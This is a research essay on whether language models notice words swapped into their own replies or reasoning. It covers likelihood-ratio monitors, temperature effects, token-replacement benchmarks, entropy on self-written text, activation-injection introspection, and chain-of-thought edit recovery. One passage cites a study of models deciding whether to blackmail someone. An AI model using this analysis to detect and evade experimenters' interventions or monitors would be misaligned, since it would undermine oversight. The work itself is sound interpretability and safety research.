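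In the model studied in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026), the cache holds about 74,000 numbers per token, spread over 36 layers. Zhang notes that it still contains no information beyond the text, because anyone with the same model could rebuild it from the tokens. This stops being true if experimenters alter the cache and leave the text alone, as *Latent Introspection* (2026) did by injecting concepts into the cache.

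The cache does not contain the finished prediction. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) point out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that each layer can use only representations from lower layers, even when higher ones have already been computed for earlier tokens. Suppose a 36-layer network has arrived at the prediction "large" by the end of layer 30. If "big" is inserted instead, it enters at layer 1, but only layers 31 to 36 can compare it with that prediction. Later tokens can use the result of the comparison only in still higher layers. But if the model writes "Wait", that word enters at layer 1 and every layer can respond to it.

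A model might also detect an altered word without using the stored prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes two ways to judge whether a word was intended. The model could recompute what it would have said, or it could consult what it computed earlier. Both methods could give the same answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

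### Numerical noise

On real computers, a model's computations when writing a text and when reading it are only approximately the same. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A program that processes a passage all at once may add numbers in a different order from one that processes it token by token. Zhang compared a saved cache with a fresh reading of the same text. The model chose the same token at all 24 steps, and the scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02.

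Such differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests using greedy decoding on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. Repeated runs matched in every token and probability when the program recomputed everything from scratch. When it reused cached work at 16-bit precision, one 7-billion-parameter model's output differed from the recomputed version in 37 per cent of tasks. One changed token can alter the rest of a task, so this percentage greatly overstates how often individual tokens changed.

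Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found far more divergence at 16 bits, with different text in every pair of runs. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's result. But when they repeated the comparison at 32 bits, no tokens changed in any of the three models they tested, which supports rounding as the cause.

Rounding could in theory leave a faint sign that the network had processed a passage all at once instead of token by token. This would be a poor clue to tampering, because a token swapped during generation goes through the network by itself, like any other, and a program may also reprocess the model's genuine text all at once.

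### The ideal monitor

Imagine a monitor that has the model's exact prediction and makes the best possible use of it. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's own sampling would produce token x at this position, and q(x) the probability that an experimenter who intervened here would insert x. Let r be the probability of an intervention, as judged before the token arrives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that x is a replacement:

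P(replaced | x) = r·q(x) / [r·q(x) + (1 − r)·p(x)]

It is easier to see what matters by writing this as odds, the probability of a replacement divided by the probability of no replacement:

odds = r / (1 − r) × q(x) / p(x)

The first factor is the monitor's initial odds that the token was replaced. The second, the likelihood ratio, is all the evidence that the token adds. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that sets a cut-off on this ratio catches at least as many replacements as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

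Suppose experimenters replace 1 token in 1,000. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the experimenters would insert it with a probability of 0.02, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds that the token is a replacement are then 2 to 999, so the chance rises only from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent. If the model instead gave the token a probability of 0.000001 and the experimenters would insert it with a probability of 0.01, as when drawing at random from a list of 100 words, the ratio is 10,000. The odds are then about 10 to 1, and the chance is about 91 per cent.

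Surprisal alone is therefore not enough. If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 1,000 and the model gives each an equal chance, every answer has a surprisal of 6.9. If an experimenter also picked numbers at random from that range, the likelihood ratio would be 1, so the answer would not help the monitor tell whether it had been replaced. A real model would also have to guess q. After one misplaced "canoe", q for "canoe" should be much higher at the next odd position. r should rise too, much as the speakers in the word-exchange experiment became alert after catching one exchange.

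Evidence can also build up over a longer insertion. The likelihood ratios of successive tokens multiply, provided that p and q for each token take the earlier ones into account. Suppose foreign text adds 0.3 per token, on average, to the natural logarithm of the ratio, too little to make any single word suspicious. Over an opening of 25 tokens, the total would typically reach about 7.5, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1,800. If 1 opening in 1,000 is foreign, that ratio raises the chance that this one is foreign to about 64 per cent.

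If the experimenter draws the replacement from the model's own distribution, q equals p for every token and the ratio is always 1. No monitor could detect such a swap, even one with access to the hidden states.

### Sampling noise and decoding settings

Random sampling makes plausible swaps hard to detect because it also regularly produces unlikely tokens. Suppose the tokens with probabilities below 0.01 have a combined probability of 2 per cent at each step. The sampler will then pick about ten such tokens in a 500-token reply. If experimenters replace 1 token in 1,000, that reply will contain an average of 0.5 replacements. A monitor that flagged every token with a probability below 0.01 would therefore raise about twenty false alarms for each replacement.

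How often unlikely tokens appear depends on the decoding settings, which control how the program turns the network's prediction into a choice. The best-known setting is the temperature, T. If the network's prediction is P(x), the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ P(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The lower the temperature T, the more sampling favours the most probable token. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero.

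Suppose the network gives "large" a probability of 0.9 and "big" a probability of 0.1, and the next word in the text is "big". An experimenter intervenes at 1 position in 1,000 and would always insert "big" if they intervened here, so q is 1.

| Temperature | Probability that the program picks "big" | Chance that "big" is a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 8% |
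| 0.25 | 0.015% | 87% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

The network's prediction and the token are the same in every row, but the right conclusion ranges from almost certainly genuine to certainly replaced. Under greedy decoding, any token that was not the top choice must have been replaced, except in near-ties that rounding could have flipped. Cetoli's swaps were therefore detectable in principle, even if the replacement had been less absurd than "canoe". Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, so any token from the discarded group would have to be a replacement.

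To use this evidence, a model would need to know its decoding settings, which the program applies outside the network. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a Gemini model to estimate its temperature, and it usually denied having one. Song and colleagues had four models from the GPT and Gemini families write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Overall, they did no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models.

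Those were mid-2025 models, and newer ones may do better. A model could also work out its sampling settings from its own text. Over a long reply, its average surprisal should match the average entropy of its predictions at a temperature of 1 and be smaller than that at lower temperatures. If the top token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 positions and was picked every time, that result would be about 190 times more likely under greedy decoding than under sampling at a temperature of 1. The model would then have more reason to suspect that an unexpected token had been altered.

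### How far the comparison with efference copies goes

Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, explain that the signals motor areas send to sensory areas need not be literal copies of commands and can begin at several stages of planning a movement. They prefer the broader term "corollary discharge" for these signals. *Pars Opercularis Underlies Efferent Predictions and Successful Auditory Feedback Processing in Speech* cites recordings in which activity in frontal regions during the 300 milliseconds before speech was associated with a weaker response to the speaker's own voice.

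A language model's prediction is like this signal in three ways. It exists before the feedback arrives, it comes from the same process that produces the output, and a later computation can compare it with the feedback.

The main difference is that a speaker's signal specifies a word the speaker has already selected, whereas a model's prediction comes before the sampler chooses a token. The network receives no information about that choice except the token itself. Greedy decoding removes much of this difference because the prediction then determines the choice.

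Speech also varies randomly from one utterance to the next. Sitek, Mathalon and colleagues (2013), in *Auditory Cortex Processes Variation in Our Own Speech*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 99 people as they repeated "ah" and later as they listened to the recording. The usual dampening of the brain's response during speech was weaker for utterances whose formants differed most from those of the previous one, and the playback responses showed no such pattern. The effect was small, and differences in pitch had no detectable effect. Still, the result suggests that the brain treats some of its own natural variation as a partial mismatch. Similarly, an ideal monitor would assign a slightly higher probability of alteration to an unlikely token, even if the sampler had drawn it. However, speech varies around a single target, while a sampler can choose between quite different words.

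The comparison with human speech fails for playback. A speaker's brain responds differently to live speech than to a recording of it, but replaying a model's own tokens after the same earlier text reproduces the states it had while writing, apart from rounding. When a model responds differently to its own text than to someone else's, as G. and Lindsey found, the cause must be the words themselves or what came before them.

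## How a model's predictions change after words it did not choose

An experimenter who swaps a word in a model's reply can look for a reaction in the text that follows or in the probability the model assigns to each word of it. The probabilities are more sensitive, because a model can finish its sentence normally while giving each word a much lower probability.

### Nineteen models with every "the" replaced

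In Cetoli's benchmark, 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered 100 short factual questions. The program replaced every "the" as they wrote, including in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The substitute was either one of 100 everyday nouns, such as "cello" or "doormat", or the phrase "Mandela effect", which means a false memory that many people share. Each model answered every question once with each substitute, making 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli excluded replies that never used "the", which made up to 15 per cent of a model's trials.

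Cetoli measured registration by comparing the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap with the average over whole unaltered answers. Across the 19 models, surprisal rose by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats, the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural. The typical probability of a token therefore fell by about 6 per cent in the model with the smallest rise and about 42 per cent in the model with the largest. Because the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, higher surprisal means that their top choices had lower probabilities.

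A jury of three language models, given the word that had replaced "the", then judged separately whether each reply had remarked on the odd word, answered correctly, derailed, or stated that someone had substituted a word. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 per cent of replies remarked on the odd word. Between 62 and 97 per cent derailed, meaning they became incoherent or repetitive, went off topic, switched language or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1 per cent mentioned a substitution.

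How often a model flagged the word did not predict how often it derailed. With the everyday nouns, Qwen2.5-14B flagged the word in 46 per cent of trials and derailed in 76 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B flagged it in only 12 per cent but derailed in 97 per cent, and Gemma 4 31B flagged it in 9 per cent and derailed in 66 per cent. Model size doesn't explain the differences in flagging. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 flagged the word about as often as the 14-billion-parameter version, and much more often than the similarly sized Llama 3.3 70B.

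Even when a model reacted to the odd word, it could be wrong about where the word came from. In the Canoeberra reply, the model treated the word as its own slip, as Lind's speakers did when they said "I mean grey". Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to the user instead. Asked how many letters are in the English alphabet, it began "There are 26 letters in cello" and then suggested that "cello" had replaced something more logical in the user's question. This is close to what happened, except that the swap was in the model's own answer.

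### What the benchmark can and cannot measure

The program kept replacing "the" while the models were commenting on earlier replacements. It inserted six of the seven uses of "cello" in the Qwen reply, which accounts for some of the reply's confusion. Cetoli tried to limit this by leaving "the" alone when its token also contained a quotation mark or other punctuation, so that a model could write that something was a typo for "the". The program would still have garbled the same remark if a model made it without quotation marks. The 0.1 per cent figure may therefore understate how often models would have reported a swap if they could have written about it freely.

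The derailment rate has a similar problem. A reply with "canoe" in place of every "the" looks repetitive and incoherent even if the model has continued exactly as planned. The judges knew about the swap, but they still had to decide how much of the incoherence came from the model rather than the swap. Replacing only one "the" per reply would avoid most of this difficulty.

The baseline for the surprisal measure may be too low. "The" usually comes before a noun or an adjective, and these are often harder to predict than the average token. Position also affects surprisal. G. and Lindsey found that when a model writes at a low temperature, its predictions become more certain as the text grows longer. The words after an early "the" would therefore have above-average surprisal even without a swap. Suppose the tokens of an unaltered answer average 0.20 nats, the eight after each "the" in that answer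 average 0.30, and the eight after each swap average 0.35. Comparing the last figure with the average for the whole answer gives a rise of 0.15 nats, but the swap caused only 0.05 of it.

A fairer baseline would be the eight tokens after the same "the" in the unaltered answer. With that baseline, the rise of 0.54 nats would probably remain, but the rise of 0.06 might not. The measure could also miss strong reactions. A model that breaks down completely and repeats itself becomes very certain of its next word, which could lower the average.

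The most important gap is the lack of a test in which a model reads the same altered answer presented as someone else's text. Without that comparison, the results cannot show whether a model reacts to "canoe" because the word replaced its own or because it makes no sense there.

### The same error in the user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made a comparison of this kind with wrong answers instead of odd words. He placed the same error either in the model's own turn, for the model to continue, or in the user's message, for the model to answer. The errors ranged from a claim that 1 + 1 is 3 to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. He then measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

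blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 28 per cent in its own turn has a blind spot of 65 per cent. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent across 14 models that were not trained to reason at length. These models could often correct an error in the user's message but continued from the same error in their own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average.

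One would expect the opposite if models checked their own output more closely than text written by others. But the tasks also differ between the two conditions. The model replies to an error in the user's message but continues from an error in its own turn, where it may treat the answer as already finished. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about conversational role, not authorship. The experiment also measured correction, so a model could have detected both errors equally well and corrected only one.

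Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show an assistant correcting itself mid-answer unless a reasoning model wrote them. A similar gap in training might explain why so many of Cetoli's models continued without comment, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model, flagged the everyday nouns in 46 per cent of trials, while gpt-oss-20B, which also reasons before answering, flagged them in only 12 per cent.

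### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured entropy, the average surprisal a model should expect from its next token:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is about 0.33 nats if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if they are equally likely. It does not depend on which token actually comes next, so researchers can use it to measure a model's certainty at every point in a text, whoever wrote it.

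For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy of its predictions was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. Because those texts differ in much more than authorship, G. and Lindsey also collected answers to the same 20 questions from Llama and four other chat models. They gave Llama all the answers as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

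To check whether Llama's prose is simply easy to predict, G. and Lindsey ran each of the five models on the answers of all five. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so no single model's answers were the easiest for all five to predict.

The gap in entropy between a model's own text and other text grew with model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no gap, while those with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. The same pattern appeared when all the models played a pirate or a scientist, so it does not depend on the usual assistant voice. But when Llama alone switched between personas, its entropy was lowest on text it had both written and read as the default assistant.

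Training mattered too. G. and Lindsey tested four versions of OLMo-3 32B, a model whose developers published it at successive stages:

| Stage | What the training does | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with others' |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicts text from elsewhere | No clear difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other formats |
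| Direct preference optimisation | Favours preferred answers over rejected ones | Lower in all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards the model's own answers when a program can confirm them | Lower in all three, with a wider gap |

The gap appeared before the last training stage, the only one in which the model learned from answers it had just written. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model does not need training on its own output to react differently to it. However, each version of OLMo read its own answers, so the text changed along with the model. Post-training makes a model's answers more uniform, and that alone could make them easier for the same model to predict.

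G. and Lindsey describe the entropy gap as implicit self-recognition. A simpler description is that models make more certain predictions when reading familiar text. A model writes by sampling from its own predictions, so its answers tend to consist of words to which it assigns high probability, and those words lead to contexts in which its next predictions are also confident. Another model's answer repeatedly puts it in less familiar contexts. This would produce the gap in all five models even if none of them represented who wrote the text.

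A model can also have low entropy while reading a text without identifying the text as its own. In a companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short passages. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries. For famous texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, the probability was near zero, although its entropy while reading them was very low.

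### How one surprising word affects the next prediction

The comparisons between whole answers don't show how a single word changes a model's certainty. To measure this, G. and Lindsey kept the preceding text fixed and varied one token. The model first made a prediction with entropy H. They appended a token from a chosen rank in that prediction, such as the most likely word or a less likely but still plausible one. If S is the surprisal of the token and H′ is the entropy of the next prediction, the results roughly followed a straight line:

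(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the proportional change in entropy. On the right, S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected under the model's predictions, and a is the model's sensitivity to that excess. The constant β is the proportional change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

Suppose a is 0.1, H is 0.5 nats and the token has a surprisal of 1.5 nats. The excess is 1 nat, twice the entropy, so the first term is 0.2. If β is 0, the entropy rises by 20 per cent to 0.6 nats. If β is −0.3, it falls by 10 per cent to 0.45 nats, even though the token was surprising.

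G. and Lindsey fitted this relation in three settings: Llama's chat model at the start of a reply, the same model reading web pages, and the base model reading web pages. The sensitivity a was similar in all three, but the constant β was strongly negative in chat and near zero on web pages.

The similar sensitivity makes it harder to interpret these reactions as self-monitoring. A base model reading a stranger's web page becomes less certain after a surprising word in much the same way as a chat model starting its own reply. The constant is more promising because it differs between the two situations, but G. and Lindsey measured the chat condition only at the first token of a reply. The first word determines a lot about the rest of the sentence, so entropy might fall sharply there regardless of who chose the word.

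The relation also explains why the model becomes more certain as it writes at low temperatures. At temperature 1, S equals H on average, so with β near zero the excesses cancel out over time. At lower temperatures, S is usually below H, and each step tends to lower the entropy slightly. G. and Lindsey saw this in the base model, whose entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high temperature.

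Cetoli's results are consistent with this, since an improbable word made later predictions less certain. But the fitted line may not hold for words as unlikely as "canoe", because G. and Lindsey drew their tokens from the model's own ranked predictions, and most of Cetoli's substitutes would have been far less likely than any of those.

### Changing the internal signal of surprise

Surprise and entropy can be correlated even if the network doesn't use surprise to set its certainty, so G. and Lindsey looked for a representation of surprise inside Llama. They sorted hidden states by the surprisal of the token the model had just read and averaged the states in each group. They then steered the model by adding numbers to its hidden states as it ran, pushing them towards one of these averages.

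Steering towards the high-surprise states raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards the low-surprise states lowered it. The text stayed the same, so the internal signal was enough to change the model's certainty. Steering had almost no effect when the states were sorted by entropy instead, so a representation can contain information about a quantity without controlling it. Steering across a range of 0.93 nats in the entropy groups moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text.

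This is good evidence that the model registers an unlikely token, because the token leaves a trace that affects later predictions. It does not establish that the trace causes the gap between a model's own text and other models' text. G. and Lindsey say surprise accounts for at least part of that gap, and they leave open how the model distinguishes the two kinds of text.

One internal difference may be more specific to a model's own output. The directions in which Llama represented surprise and entropy when it read its own replies were nearly unrelated to those it used when it read replies from a small Qwen model in the same conversation format. This could mean that the network tracks the origin of text, or it could reflect differences between the writing of a 70-billion-parameter model and that of a 3-billion-parameter one.

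### Openings that conflict with a planned topic

A prefill can also contradict a choice the model was about to make. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama's chat model to "think of a food", it tended to choose the same few foods, while the base model's choices varied much more. The chat model had apparently narrowed its topic before writing the first word.

They then took a short opening that the chat model had written in response to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" after a request to describe haggis. They placed it after either that request or the open-ended one and measured entropy over the rest of the reply. In all eight subject areas, the chat model was less certain when the opening followed the open-ended request, where it would probably have chosen something else. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed a choice the model had not yet made.

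Unlike Cetoli's design, this one rules out style and fluency as explanations for the difference, because the inserted words are identical in both conditions and the same model wrote them. But the requests differ, and "Haggis is" would surprise any reader more after "think of a food" than after "describe haggis". The chat model's higher entropy could therefore come from a conflict with its planned topic or just from the abrupt opening. A useful control would be an equally abrupt opening about the food the model was going to choose.

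### Registration without report

Cetoli's models reacted to swaps that they almost never reported, much as Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after errors they did not report. Unprompted reports are also rare when the inserted text is less absurd than "canoe". Wang and colleagues replaced an earlier assistant turn and asked 14 models to continue the conversation. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted, although several others could detect it better than chance when asked.

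*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a larger gap between what models register internally and what they report. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models, left the text alone, and asked each model whether its computation had changed. He also ran sham trials, in which he altered nothing. The models' answers distinguished real alterations from shams no better than guessing. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the alteration with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy in the two models for which he had calibrated the alteration's strength. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but expressed less confidence in it after a real alteration.

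Whether a model reports an injected concept can depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *Latent Introspection*, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into its cache, although a signal of the injection was strong in its later layers and weakened just before the output. When the prompt explained how a model might access such information, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0.2 to only 0.8 per cent.

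But a trace that a researcher can detect may be weak evidence that the model can detect it too. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and trained a probe to identify which one. Early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 37.2 per cent even before training, when the network's weights were random, because an alteration spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned to use it.

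### Why registration is not yet self-monitoring

Surprisal compares a token with the model's own earlier prediction, but a language model makes such predictions for any text, including text it didn't write. A model's reaction counts as self-monitoring in the narrow sense only if it depends on the model's own choice as well as on how odd the word is. The entropy gap comes closer to meeting this condition than Cetoli's surprisal measure because it varies with who wrote the text, though familiarity could also produce it. The prefill result is stronger evidence because the inserted words stay the same, but an abrupt opening could explain it. A cache-patching experiment in the same paper suggests that Llama judges whether someone prefilled its answer using a separate mechanism from the one that produces these changes in entropy.

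Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe the same ambiguity in experiments on activations. If every trial is either normal or altered, "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often misclassified these as alterations of their activations, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Cetoli's trials have the same limitation, because every word the program inserted also made no sense.

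## Editing a model's reasoning and measuring recovery

When speakers hear their pitch shifted, they usually adjust their voices to offset part of the shift. The closest counterpart in a language model is recovery, in which an experimenter introduces an error into a step of the model's reasoning and the model still reaches the right answer. Recovery is easy to count but hard to interpret, because a model can reach the right answer without noticing the edit.

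Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They had a second model write a mistaken version of one sentence of the reasoning, substituted it for the original and let the first model write the rest. The final answer often changed on algebra word problems but rarely on easy school science questions. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was ignoring its written reasoning, whereas later studies count it as a successful recovery.

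### Seven edits to correct reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. All nine had solved every problem, so difficulty was unlikely to explain a failure after an edit. They cut each model's own correct reasoning at about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length and made one of seven edits. The same model then continued from the edited text eight times.

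The last column of the table gives the median change in reasoning length across the nine models, not counting the inserted text.

| Edit | What the experimenters did | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's step | Added a correct next step | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded all the reasoning so far | −37% |
| Random characters | Made the last step unreadable | +18% |
| Wikipedia text | Replaced the last step with an unrelated paragraph | +158% |
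| Wrong step | Added a plausible but false next step | +16% |
| False fact | Inserted an invented mathematical statement | +20% |
| Unrelated opening | Replaced the last step with the start of reasoning about another topic | +35% |

The main measure was majority robustness, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. It was close to 100 per cent for most models and edits. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. When the experimenters added a wrong step 30 per cent of the way through the reasoning on logic problems, that model answered 63 per cent correctly, while the other eight answered 94 per cent or more. With five wrong steps, each separated by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, the smallest model scored 46 per cent and the others scored 85 to 99 per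 cent.

A model can get a near-perfect majority robustness score even if one in ten of its continuations is wrong. If each continuation has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a problem will pass the five-out-of-eight test 99.5 per cent of the time. Some of the wrong steps may also have been harmless. The experimenters had a language model write them, and the example they print is a correct restatement of the problem. Lanham and colleagues had a similar difficulty, and estimated that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80 per cent of the time.

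The final answer does not show how much extra text a model wrote after an edit. Average increases in length do, but they can mislead. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote more than four times as much after every edit, including the harmless ones, probably more because of how it resumes interrupted reasoning than because of recovery. Von Recum and colleagues compared each continuation with the original reasoning. Comparing it instead with an unedited continuation from the same point would separate the effect of resuming from that of recovery.

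### Expressions of doubt

Models often wrote something like "Wait, no" just after an edit. To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model read the next 20 sentences and judge whether each suggested that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant material. In unedited reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. The proportion rose sharply after every kind of edit except paraphrase, then returned to the unedited level within about five sentences. The rise was smallest when another model had added a correct step.

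The baseline of 0.153 may be inflated by false alarms. In a validation set, the classifier caught nearly all the doubtful sentences but also wrongly flagged about 24 of 200 ordinary ones, or 12 per cent. If the error rate were the same in real reasoning, most of the baseline would be false alarms. The rise after an edit is more reliable, because false alarms should affect the sentences before and after the edit about equally.

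An expression of doubt doesn't always mean the model has found an error. One model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after a correct step from another model, then carried on. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90 per cent of the reflections in eight reasoning models' unedited output confirmed an answer the model had already given. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" before the right answer becomes likely from later uses that only recheck it. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, doubt was only slightly more common in continuations that ended correctly.

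Paraphrasing had the opposite effect from the other edits. It reduced the proportion of doubtful sentences to 0.068 in the reworded text, and the models continued in a similarly confident style, with a proportion of 0.076. Seven of the nine models wrote between 22 and 62 per cent less, while the other two wrote more than three times as much. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit.

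Von Recum and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing removed the hesitations that help models correct themselves. This is plausible, but paraphrasing was also the only edit that changed all the earlier reasoning. A second language model judged the meaning unchanged in 92 to 98 per cent of sampled paraphrases, depending on the subject, so a few paraphrases may have lost or altered a step.

The paraphrase result makes it harder to interpret doubt as a sign of self-monitoring. A paraphrase replaces most of the model's own wording, so an ideal monitor would have plenty of evidence of interference. A probe trained on the models' activations could tell paraphrased reasoning from the original with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, better than for most other edits. Yet the models expressed less doubt. Doubt seems to be more closely related to strange content and the style of the preceding text than to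 authorship.

Errors that a model makes on its own can also leave an internal trace without being corrected. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning well, while the models' stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for incorrect reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. Copying activations from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning made the output incoherent, so the experiment gave no evidence that models use the signal the probe detected to correct themselves.

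### When another model continues the reasoning

If recovery came from self-monitoring, a model should recover better from edits to its own reasoning than from edits to another model's. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by letting one model write the first 30 per cent, making an edit and having a different model continue. These are the majority robustness scores:

| Who continues the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote the beginning | R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote the beginning | QwQ-32B wrote the beginning |
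|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The score depends almost entirely on which model continues the reasoning. Replacing the smallest model with QwQ-32B as the continuer adds about 30 percentage points, whoever wrote the beginning, while switching the writer changes the score by at most about 3. The table shows no clear advantage for models continuing their own text. The three models average 86.2 per cent when they continue their own reasoning and 85.8 per cent when they continue another's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each model appears equally often as writer and as continuer in each average, so differences in ability cancel out.

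A model reading someone else's reasoning has no earlier choice of its own to compare with the edit. It can still predict each word, but the unedited text should also depart from those predictions more often than the model's own writing would, making the edit stand out less. If recovery depended on that comparison, it should be worse with someone else's reasoning, but it is only slightly worse. The simplest explanation is that a strong model can solve the problem from almost any starting point. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unedited reasoning passed between models, where success may come partly from the receiving model's own competence.

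This result does not rule out self-monitoring. QwQ-32B's recovery rate is so close to 100 per cent that it has little room to do better on its own text, and the other two models were both trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, so their writing may be similar. A model might also use different processes for its own text and foreign text, and recover equally well with both. But explaining the result does not require a check that only the writer could perform.

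In *Thought Branches* (2025), models seemed to respond to how well an inserted sentence fitted the surrounding reasoning rather than to who had written it. The paper studied scenarios in which models decide whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence of the reasoning with one from outside the model had little effect on the decision, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode the new sentence. Sentences the same model had written in other contexts also had little effect. A replacement that the model generated at that point in the reasoning had a much larger effect.

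### Models that identify a bad thought but follow it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about recovery. They used four kinds of unhelpful reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question. They first tested whether models could identify these, for example by showing a model a passage and asking whether it was about the given question. Five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters identified every kind well except wrong solutions, and the larger models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly.

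Yang and colleagues then placed the same passages at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of passage, and in the worst case the model lost 92 per cent of its original accuracy. When they inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although larger models were better at identifying such passages. Larger models in two other model families also recovered less well from these short insertions.

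The two studies differ mainly in how much of its own correct reasoning the model can return to. Von Recum and colleagues left at least the first tenth of that reasoning largely intact in most conditions, and usually altered or added only one step. Yang and colleagues gave the model no reasoning of its own, and their full-length passages often ended with an answer to the wrong question. They also did not restrict the test to problems that every model could solve. In the first study, early edits did more harm than later ones, which fits the idea that models recover better when they have more of their own reasoning to return to. However, neither study varied the amount of the model's own reasoning before an otherwise identical insertion.

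Yang and colleagues also read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's successes and 30 of its failures after short unrelated openings. In 16 of the successes, the model identified that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when writing the final response, and in five it guessed correctly. In 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped to re-evaluate itself but checked only steps within the irrelevant reasoning. Counting such pauses would have made these failures look like careful self-monitoring.

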